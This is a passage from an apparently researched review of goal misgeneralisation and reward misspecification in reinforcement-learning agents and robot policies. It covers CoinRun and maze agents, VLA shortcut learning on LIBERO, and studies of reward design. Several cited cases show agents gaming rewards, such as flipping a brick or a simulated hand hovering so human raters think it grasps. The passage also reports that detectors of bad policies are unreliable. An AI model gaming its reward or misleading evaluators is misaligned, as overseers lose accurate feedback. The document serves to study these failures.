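In another experiment, an agent pursued the wrong goal when it ran for longer than it had in training. It earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One version trained on attempts of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were nearly always useful. In attempts of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A version trained on attempts of 100 steps behaved correctly. A robot that passes short trials could similarly go wrong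 later in a long shift, once it has changed its surroundings.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues studied what happens under flawed rewards as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for the video game Riverraid. For each one, they also defined a true reward that measured the intended goal. They trained policies of different sizes on the flawed reward and scored them on both. The largest policies had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the policies grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

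In one traffic problem, similar to one that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, the flawed reward was average speed. Small policies steered their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, and only policies above a certain size learned to block the slip road. The true reward also fell when the researchers increased capability in other ways, by letting a traffic policy control its acceleration more finely or by training a Riverraid policy for longer.

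Some of the true rewards are debatable. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy restricted social contact earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a need for them. In the insulin simulation, the larger policy reduced the patient's medical risk but cost more. The traffic results are more convincing because few people would accept a car that never joins the road.

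The flawed rewards were not obviously bad, since in most cases they correlated positively with the true reward, even under the policies that exploited them.

Sudden drops make monitoring difficult because developers often judge a new system by how its predecessors behaved. Tests on the smaller traffic policies would have given little warning of what the larger ones did. The drop occurred between policies of different sizes, so the danger for a robot might come when a software update installs a larger model.

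Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's choices with those of a smaller policy known to be acceptable, and treated large differences as suspicious. A detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and each of the three reported detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Each task included only 10 to 23 policies, so the exact figures mean little, but no detector was reliable across tasks.

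### Agents that learn two goals in sequence

Developers usually train a robot in several stages, so an earlier stage may affect what the robot pursues after a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this effect in simulated agents.

The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which they received as images. Each training maze contained a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so there were 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left out blue goals at this stage because they expected them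 to give the same results as red ones. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which together with the original 12 made 108 agents for the main analysis.

Next they put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The agents had never faced such a choice in training. Some objects were green or had one of two new shapes, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was a separate evaluation environment, in which each agent made 100 attempts.

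To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young used Elo scores, a system devised for ranking chess players. Each object has a score V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If a red cross scores 200 points more than a blue ring, the agent should pick the cross about 76% of the time. If the ring also scores 200 points more than a green circle, the researchers can predict, without testing that pair, that the agent should pick the cross over the circle about 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring, the ring to the circle and the circle to the cross.

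The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The 89.73% figure covers a larger group of about 298 agents, many of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

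The scores also show which features the agents had learned to pursue. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. In the earlier test with the yellow gem, however, the agent favoured colour over shape, so neither preference is universal.

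Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, while its preference for the new feature stayed weak. For example, an agent trained to find a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could greatly change the final preferences for such pairs of goals, but order had no strong effect when the goals had no features in common.

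Brown and Young explain these results with a model of training that they call latent policy gradients. In the model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the level is 1, already reproduces the pattern:

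| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After the agent has trained on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, and red and cross gain 0.25 each. The second stage doesn't reduce the value of diamonds, which stays at 0.5.

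The full model lets some features be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. If training runs to completion without distracting objects, each stage changes a list of hidden values w as follows:

w_new = w_old + [(L − φ·S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here φ lists the goal's features, L is the fixed level, and S is a table of how easily agents learn each feature and how features affect one another. The term L − φ·S w_old is the gap between the level and the goal's current value. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 adjustable numbers once for all 298 agents.

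From training history alone, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was correct for 77.28%, so earlier training mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct for 87.10%, which suggests that order explains little of the overall variation. The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model, but its error barely rose when they held out a quarter of the training histories. The model's accuracy was 79.03% on a measure that ignores attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

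Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, with one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. If robots behave like these agents, retraining a robot on a corrected reward could leave its old goal partly in place.

### Whether such agents have goals

A sceptic could say that "goal" is only a loose label for poor generalisation, and that it adds nothing to the observation that the CoinRun agent has learned to run right and jump over things. In the forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner makes a related objection to the word "agent". He argues that it suggests planning, and recommends saying "policy" until someone has looked inside the network and found planning there. Some commenters replied that people can often predict a system's outward behaviour well by treating it as an agent, whatever is going on inside.

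Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese, for example, might be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. Another difficulty is that every policy is optimal for some reward function, if the function fits closely enough. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this second problem by counting only goals about the state of the world, such as the mouse's position, and excluding goals about the system's own actions.

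The definition used for CoinRun already allows for much of this. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent-or-device test is based on the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. The test can only compare how well the descriptions "agent" and "device" fit the system.

The maze agents' scores on some pairs predicted their scores on others well, which counts against the version of the sceptic's claim that equates poor generalisation with erratic behaviour. However, an agent can be consistent without having a goal in any richer sense. Simple attractions of different strengths, such as a stronger attraction to crosses than to rings, would also produce consistent scores, and the model that Brown and Young fitted is close to that. The agents also failed to pursue most of the objects they met, so the scores partly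 reflect which objects they ignored.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always in the top-right part of the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, but predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. It pursued different goals in different mazes, so "goes to the corner" is a poor description of its behavior.

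Eleven of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that corresponded to that number. The edit did not work for every location, and moving the real cheese redirected the agent better, so other mechanisms in the network probably also guide it. Still, changing the network's record of a target's position changed where the agent went. This is stronger evidence for a goal than consistent choices are, though it does not show that the agent plans.

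An agent's mistaken beliefs about the world can also make its goal harder to identify. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be seeking the coin, having learned that coins are always there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and the real environment limit what observers can infer about its goals.

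Describing an agent by its goal is useful for oversight when it lets people predict more than the low score they would expect from an agent that generalises poorly. People could predict that the CoinRun agent would go through the wall if they knew that it moves right. They can likewise predict that the sphere agent will do worse than random with a bad guide if they know that it follows its partner.

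### What small simulated worlds can establish

Simulations are good at establishing causes because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Moving only the coin in CoinRun shows that the agent was not relying on it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, which shows that the coin's fixed position had caused it. The effects also recur across experiments. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated training from different random starting points, and Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the same preference for a corner in their own mazes while testing minimax-regret training.

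The experiments do not show how often wrong goals arise in real robots. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is. Published demonstrations also do not show how many other attempts produced no wrong goal. Wrong goals could be more common in real robots, because their cameras record many more incidental features than a maze contains, and any of these might become a shortcut. But training on varied data could make wrong goals less common by breaking many of the coincidences that misled the agents in the mazes.

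Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of such failures by taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, varying them in tests and counting how many lead the agent to pursue a wrong goal. For a robot arm, these features would include the camera angle, the background and the usual position of each object.

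## Tests of robots that learn from demonstrations

The maze agents learned from rewards, but most robot policies learn mainly by copying people, and they can learn to respond to the wrong cue. Suppose a developer trains a driving policy on recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy may learn to brake when the light is on, regardless of what a pedestrian ahead is doing. It would match the recordings very well but fail on the road, where the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking. In a 2019 paper, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this problem causal confusion, in which a policy learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it.

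If a robot takes instructions, they should affect how it moves. Since 2025, several groups have tested how often something in the robot's view, rather than the instruction, determines which task it performs.

### Shortcuts in patchwork data

Developers have trained many general-purpose robot policies on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three of these policies in a simulator in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The training data includes both tasks, the spoon task in a set of recordings called Bridge and the can task only in a set called RT-1. The researchers conclude that the policies relied more on how the scene looked than on the instruction.

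Different teams independently recorded the datasets in the collection. Each dataset has its own rooms, cameras and list of tasks, usually fewer than ten. Of the 182,158 tasks that Xing and colleagues counted, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. A policy can therefore use the room to narrow down the task.

They measured the strength of such coincidences with information theory. Entropy, H, is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers (bits) that it takes to pin down a value: 1 bit for two equally likely tasks, 3 bits for eight. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one factor reveals about another. Let u be the task and v the camera angle. The normalised mutual information,

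2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

runs from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other.

Suppose two datasets of equal size share no tasks and no camera angles, and tasks and angles vary independently within each. The angle then reveals which dataset a recording belongs to and nothing more, so I(u, v) is 1 bit. The entropy of the task across the whole collection is the average of its entropies within the two datasets, plus 1 bit for which dataset it is. The same holds for the angle. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the normalised mutual information is

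2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common angles in each dataset, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. With eight of each, C is 12 and the result is 0.25. Variety within the datasets weakens the coincidence but does not remove it, because the angle still identifies the dataset with certainty and so rules out half the tasks.

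Removing the coincidence requires the datasets to overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the coincidence when datasets share some tasks or angles, and this limit falls to 0 when they share all of them. However, their proof holds only if the shared items are equally common in both datasets. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two angles, but the first task and the first angle each make up 99% of one dataset and 1% of the other. The limit would be 0, but the true value is about 0.86. A few crossover recordings may therefore do little, which is consistent with the maze experiments, where ordinary training sometimes needed distinguishing cases to make up 10% of the data.

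The researchers then trained three policies in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the bowl's starting position varied. One dataset paired certain positions with one range of camera angles, and a second paired other positions with another range. The researchers switched these pairings in the tests. When each range was narrow and the two were far apart, the policies failed completely. All three had some success when the ranges were wider or closer together, including π0, which had already been trained on a lot of other robot data. Adding more bowl positions helped the two policies that receive instructions but not the third, which receives only images. Xing and colleagues chose the ranges to find the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so these tests show the direction of the effect but not its usual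 size.

More variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate fell to zero, because each new angle was another cue the policy could use to identify the task.

They also ran the experiment on a real robot arm. They trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag there, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers then switched the cameras, the robot often fetched the bag paired with that camera in training instead of the one in the instruction. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

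| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 40 demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations were correct, but the robot could have learned from them either to fetch the bag in the instruction or to fetch the bag that goes with this camera, which makes the case a physical example of goal misgeneralisation. The two columns also separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. With the third object in the data, the robot attempted the instructed task every time but still failed a quarter of the time. The percentages are rough because there were only ten attempts per condition.

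In another experiment, the arm learned to move a banana in front of one background and a watermelon in front of another, again with a different camera for each. The policy had a shortcut score of 0.8. The researchers then digitally swapped the fruits between the training images, which substantially reduced the use of shortcuts. They have not shown that this editing works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, or identified which shortcuts the policies trained on that collection use.

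### Stress tests built on LIBERO

LIBERO's standard test has four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and many policies complete more than 90% of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts, so a policy could score well by memorising.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies, changing one feature of the tasks at a time. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under the same two changes, respectively. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, though some put the camera at twice its usual distance. New lighting and backgrounds lowered most policies' success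 rates less.

Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest fall of the seven kinds of change. Changing the task itself showed that the robot understood language less well than this result suggests. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the cases they examined, the robot carried out the original task, for example fetching the alphabet soup when told to fetch the butter.

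Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour with a bottle of salad dressing. When they put a can of soup in the bottle's place, the robot took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air at the usual spot. The robot still fetched the dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". These are single illustrations, but the success rates are consistent with them. OpenVLA and π0, which exceed 90% on the standard test, scored 0% on the Goal set after the objects were moved, and the newer π0.5 scored 38%.

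A robot arm that closes on empty air is hard to classify, because it moves skilfully towards a place but achieves nothing. A robot that fetches the soup when told to fetch the butter is more clearly competently doing the wrong task.

### Whether VLAs ignore their instructions

Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies tend to ignore instructions completely. *LangGap*, by Hou and Zhao (2026), attributes this to LIBERO's scenes, most of which have only one task, so a policy can tell what to do from the picture alone. Hou and Zhao also cite an audit showing that instructions are repetitive across VLA training datasets, with fewer than 2% linguistically unique.

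The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal set share a single scene, so a policy can't tell from the scene alone which task to do. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran OpenVLA-OFT without any instruction. It still completed 83% of the Spatial tasks, 98% of the Object tasks and 85% of the Long tasks, but only 10% of the Goal tasks, which is what a policy would score by doing the same one of the ten every time. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, cite an experiment in which OpenVLA-OFT received the instruction for a different Goal task and completed that task 97% of the time. The policy evidently uses the instruction when it needed it in training to tell tasks apart.

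"Ignore" is therefore too strong. From a close study of individual attempts, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that an instruction calls up one of the routines in the demonstrations, which the robot then adjusts by sight. Asked to put a plate on a cabinet, π0.5 neatly put a bowl there, as it had learned to do. When the researchers moved a target object by 10 cm, the robot followed it. When they swapped two objects, it often went to the one now in the familiar place. In all nine tests that combined the two changes, the robot used its cameras to track the displaced object in the familiar place, not the object that the instruction named.

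While π0.5 was working on one task, they also replaced the network's internal record of the scene and instruction with the record for another task. In 109 of 200 attempts, the arm ended nearer to the other task's object, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, partly because the replacement also cut off its current view of the scene. The result is good evidence that this part of the network influences which object the robot goes for, comparable to the evidence from the edit that sent the maze agent to a false cheese.

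*LIBERO-MOR*, a larger stress test by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), kept the original instructions but added irrelevant clauses. A single added clause cut the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and another policy, AVA-VLA, to less than 2% of their normal levels, while five other policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of theirs. A policy that ignored language would not have been affected, so OpenVLA-OFT must have been responding to the words, even though it can succeed in many scenes without an instruction.

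Robots can also act when they are given no instruction. Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in the Goal scene. All six started moving on every attempt, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Two versions of GR00T, a policy from the chip maker NVIDIA, also completed some task in 61% to 73% of attempts when the instruction described an impossible action. Every demonstration in the training data begins with an instruction and ends with a finished task, and some developers delete the pauses, so the policies have no example of waiting to copy. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six. After additional training on examples of holding still, the robot no longer completed tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but its arm sometimes moved, and it still started moving when asked for something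 impossible.

### What the robots did instead

Most of these tests record only whether the robot completed the instructed task, so they do not show whether a robot that failed did something else instead. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes, each describing a feasible task that the policy had not practised in that scene. They counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learned for that scene.

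| Policy | New task, as instructed | Old task | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 21.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% |

The middle column is some of the clearest evidence so far of competent robots doing the wrong task, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what they pursue. It does not show that the robots could have done the right task. To test that, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from each scene in one group of the new tasks. With the same instructions, average success on those tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so at least some of the earlier failures were not due to inability. The remaining 60% are harder to interpret, because the robots may have lacked the skill to do the new tasks even without the old object present.

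Their remedy points to a lack of skill as well. At each step, a program computes the robot's movement with the instruction and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without),

where setting ω above 1 gives the words more influence. Using a separately trained policy for the "without" part, this reduced π0.5's completion of old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%, but raised its completion of the instructed tasks only from 13.2% to 21.7%. Many of the attempts that no longer ended in the old task must have ended in neither. The robot may have been unable to do the new task, or the exaggeration may have made its movements clumsier.

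Chen, Hou and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction in ways meant to expose memorised behaviour, then hand-sorted 381 attempts by π0.5. The robot fell back on familiar behaviour in 69% of attempts, followed the change at least approximately in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. Some changes were small enough that the familiar behaviour could still be right. Excluding those, the robot fell back on familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291 attempts. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and mostly agreed. GR00T gave similar results. Because the researchers picked changes likely to cause trouble, the percentages show how these policies fail, but not how often they would fail in use.

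A robot can pick up the wrong object without having the wrong goal. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorts the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 tasks that neither had trained on. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misread a description of a place. Asked for "the middle bowl", for example, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one of the row on the table. In almost a quarter, it took the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk. In a similar share, it reached the right target but moved too far or too hard, which is a capability failure. Taking the can could also be a capability failure, if the policy can't tell a can from a milk carton, or training may have biased the policy toward the can. Telling which would take a further test, such as asking for the milk in a scene with no can.

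Some robots mix up parts of several tasks, though they perform each part competently. In a study of household work, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a robot picked up a chicken and put it on the shoe rack, and another time brought a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge. The same study also lists failures to grasp, to open things and to find a way through the room, but these show a lack of ability rather than a mix-up of tasks.

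Much of the remaining published data does not show whether a robot carried out the wrong task or failed at the right one. Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on 59 new tasks in familiar scenes, and its success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4%. When only the destination changed, for instance from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 attempts. They conclude that the policy disregards the words for the destination, which is plausible given Fang and colleagues' results. But they counted only successes, so their data do not distinguish a robot that put the bowl on the plate as usual from one that dropped it on the way to the stove.

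LIBERO-MOR has this limitation on a larger scale. Its 93,800 attempts cover seven policies and 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The policies' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. Blocking part of the camera image reduced success the most, to a third of the normal rate on average. Delaying the arm's movement after the policy's command reduced it to just under half. Inability is the natural explanation for that drop, because the delay acts after the policy has chosen what to do. For the added clauses that made OpenVLA-OFT fail, the published results don't show whether the arm froze, fumbled or did something else well. The drops in LIBERO-Plus after a change of camera or starting pose are similarly ambiguous. *Language2Drive* (2026) raises the same problem for driving models, where a car that carries out one request more often than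 another may be disregarding the second request or be unable to execute it.

Researchers could fix much of this with little effort in simulation. The simulator already tracks every object's position, so a program can check after each step whether the robot has completed any of the tasks possible in the scene, whereas on a real robot someone has to watch the videos. Jang and colleagues ran this check in simulation. They also recorded whether the gripper touched anything and whether the arm had moved more than 5 cm, to distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt.

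### Newer policies and better data

Recent policies perform better under changed conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboSeed* that a version of a policy called ABot-M0 completed 8,027 of the 10,030 tasks in LIBERO-Plus, or 80.03%, without training on any of the benchmark's variations. The best policy Fei and colleagues had tested a year earlier reached 69.6%, and the researchers needed over 20,000 extra recordings of varied scenes to bring a similar policy to about 80%. ABot-M0 did worst with a changed starting pose (61%) and a changed camera (66%), the conditions that had hurt earlier policies most. It attempted each task only once, so the results are little evidence of how consistently it would perform on any given task.

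This progress is mostly in skill. ABot-M0 scored 84% on the tasks with altered instructions, but those instructions only reword the original task, so a policy could pass by recognising the scene. The 80% therefore does not show whether the robot would switch to a different task when told to. RoboSeed does not include tests like those of Fang and colleagues, which would show this.

Changing the training data addresses the problem more directly. Chen, Hou and colleagues collected demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements because the objects are in different places, and trained the policy on matching pairs together. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same total number of demonstrations. In simulated tests with swapped objects, it rose from 36% to 59%. Their first attempt at making such pairs in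 simulation lowered success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. They had mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the image did not clearly show which movement was right.

Hou and Zhao tried the complementary approach of teaching several instructions in the same scene, with less success. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from about 4% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when the data for all 40 standard tasks was mixed in. They adjusted only a small part of the network, so fuller retraining might do better. Still, a modest number of corrective examples can evidently have little effect when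 mixed with a larger number of ordinary ones.

A robot that reliably does the task it is told to do may still not respond to corrections about how to do it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Both general VLAs and models designed to follow instructions better consistently had trouble with the second kind. The paper suggests this happens because a recording usually comes with one sentence naming the task, while the movements change from moment to moment. The policy can then learn to treat the sentence as a label for the whole routine, so when a supervisor says "hold it by the handle", the robot may carry on as before.

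## Tests of robots trained with rewards

A robot trained with rewards learns from scores for its own attempts, so it can find movements that nobody demonstrated. Some of these movements raise the score without completing the task. The earliest well-known cases in robotics involved simple rewards and were easy to spot on video. In more recent cases, the robot gets better at its task while making one particular mistake more often.

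### Two early examples

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues in *Specification gaming* (2020), one reward for this task measured the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Instead of stacking the brick, the arm earned the reward by flipping it over, which raised the bottom face. The reward did not require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

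The second example, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), used human judgments instead of a hand-written formula. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and a program fitted a reward to their choices. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people were judging a flat image, so neither their choices nor the reward captured depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge.

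Learning from people's choices still had advantages. The same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

### How people design rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers that trained driving policies with rewards, and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from their authors. One test compares a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards were clear enough to score both drives, and the drive that ended in a crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

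A harder test is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points and a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway earns 5 points for distance and loses 50 for the crash, a total of −45, which four and a half successful trips would offset. Driving therefore earns more than parking as long as the car covers more than 50 km per crash (45 km of successful trips and the 5 km before the crash), even though the penalty for crashing is five times the value of a trip.

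All nine rewards failed this test. Even the strictest favoured driving with a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, and the study does not cover the rewards that companies use in commercial cars. A light penalty for crashes also has a practical purpose, because a policy that still drives badly may respond to a heavy one by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

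Many of the reward functions also encouraged habits that usually go with good driving. At least 13 of the 19 papers used this technique, called reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers can use shaping without changing which policy is best, as with the parcel robot's bonus for getting closer to the right bench. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, but none discussed a guarantee that it would leave the best policy unchanged.

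Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained policy behaved acceptably. This probably catches the worst mistakes, and Knox and colleagues suspect it is why they saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. But it may also produce a reward that works only with the learning algorithm the designers used.

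Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a simple grid world, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and was meant to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants assigned a number to each of four conditions, from "hungry and thirsty" to "neither".

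For 53% of participants, the best policy under their reward failed at the assigned task in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners. A common cause was that people scored how good each condition was and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 again and again, even though the ranking of the conditions looks sensible.

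Booth and colleagues also found evidence of overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one standard learning algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did after training on them. The rankings for discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

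Most of the participants were students, and the task was a toy problem with no robot, but a real robot's task has far more than four conditions to score. The participants could have avoided the problem by giving 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added hints.

One response is to test a reward against people's judgements before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between ways of behaving. According to the paper, the measure may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. Someone fooled by the hovering hand, for instance, would have approved a bad reward.

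### Reward models that watch video

A hand-written reward for stacking depends on the positions of the bricks. A simulator provides these positions, but a real robot usually has only camera images. RoboReward, the reward model that Lee and colleagues built, and the later Robometer both start from a model trained on images and text. They take a video and a written instruction instead of positions, so one model can score many tasks without a new formula for each.

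RoboReward rates the progress of a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Recorded failures were scarce, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful attempts by cutting a video short or pairing it with an instruction the robot had not carried out. They compared 22 models on 2,831 robot recordings. Their two models ranked first and fourth, but no model did well on every kind of task.

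They also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better robot. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies with versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy. A version's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated at 0.83 with the robot's eventual success rate, and they concluded that testing a reward model on such recordings is a useful guide to how training will turn out. The success rate does not show which mistakes remained or became more common.

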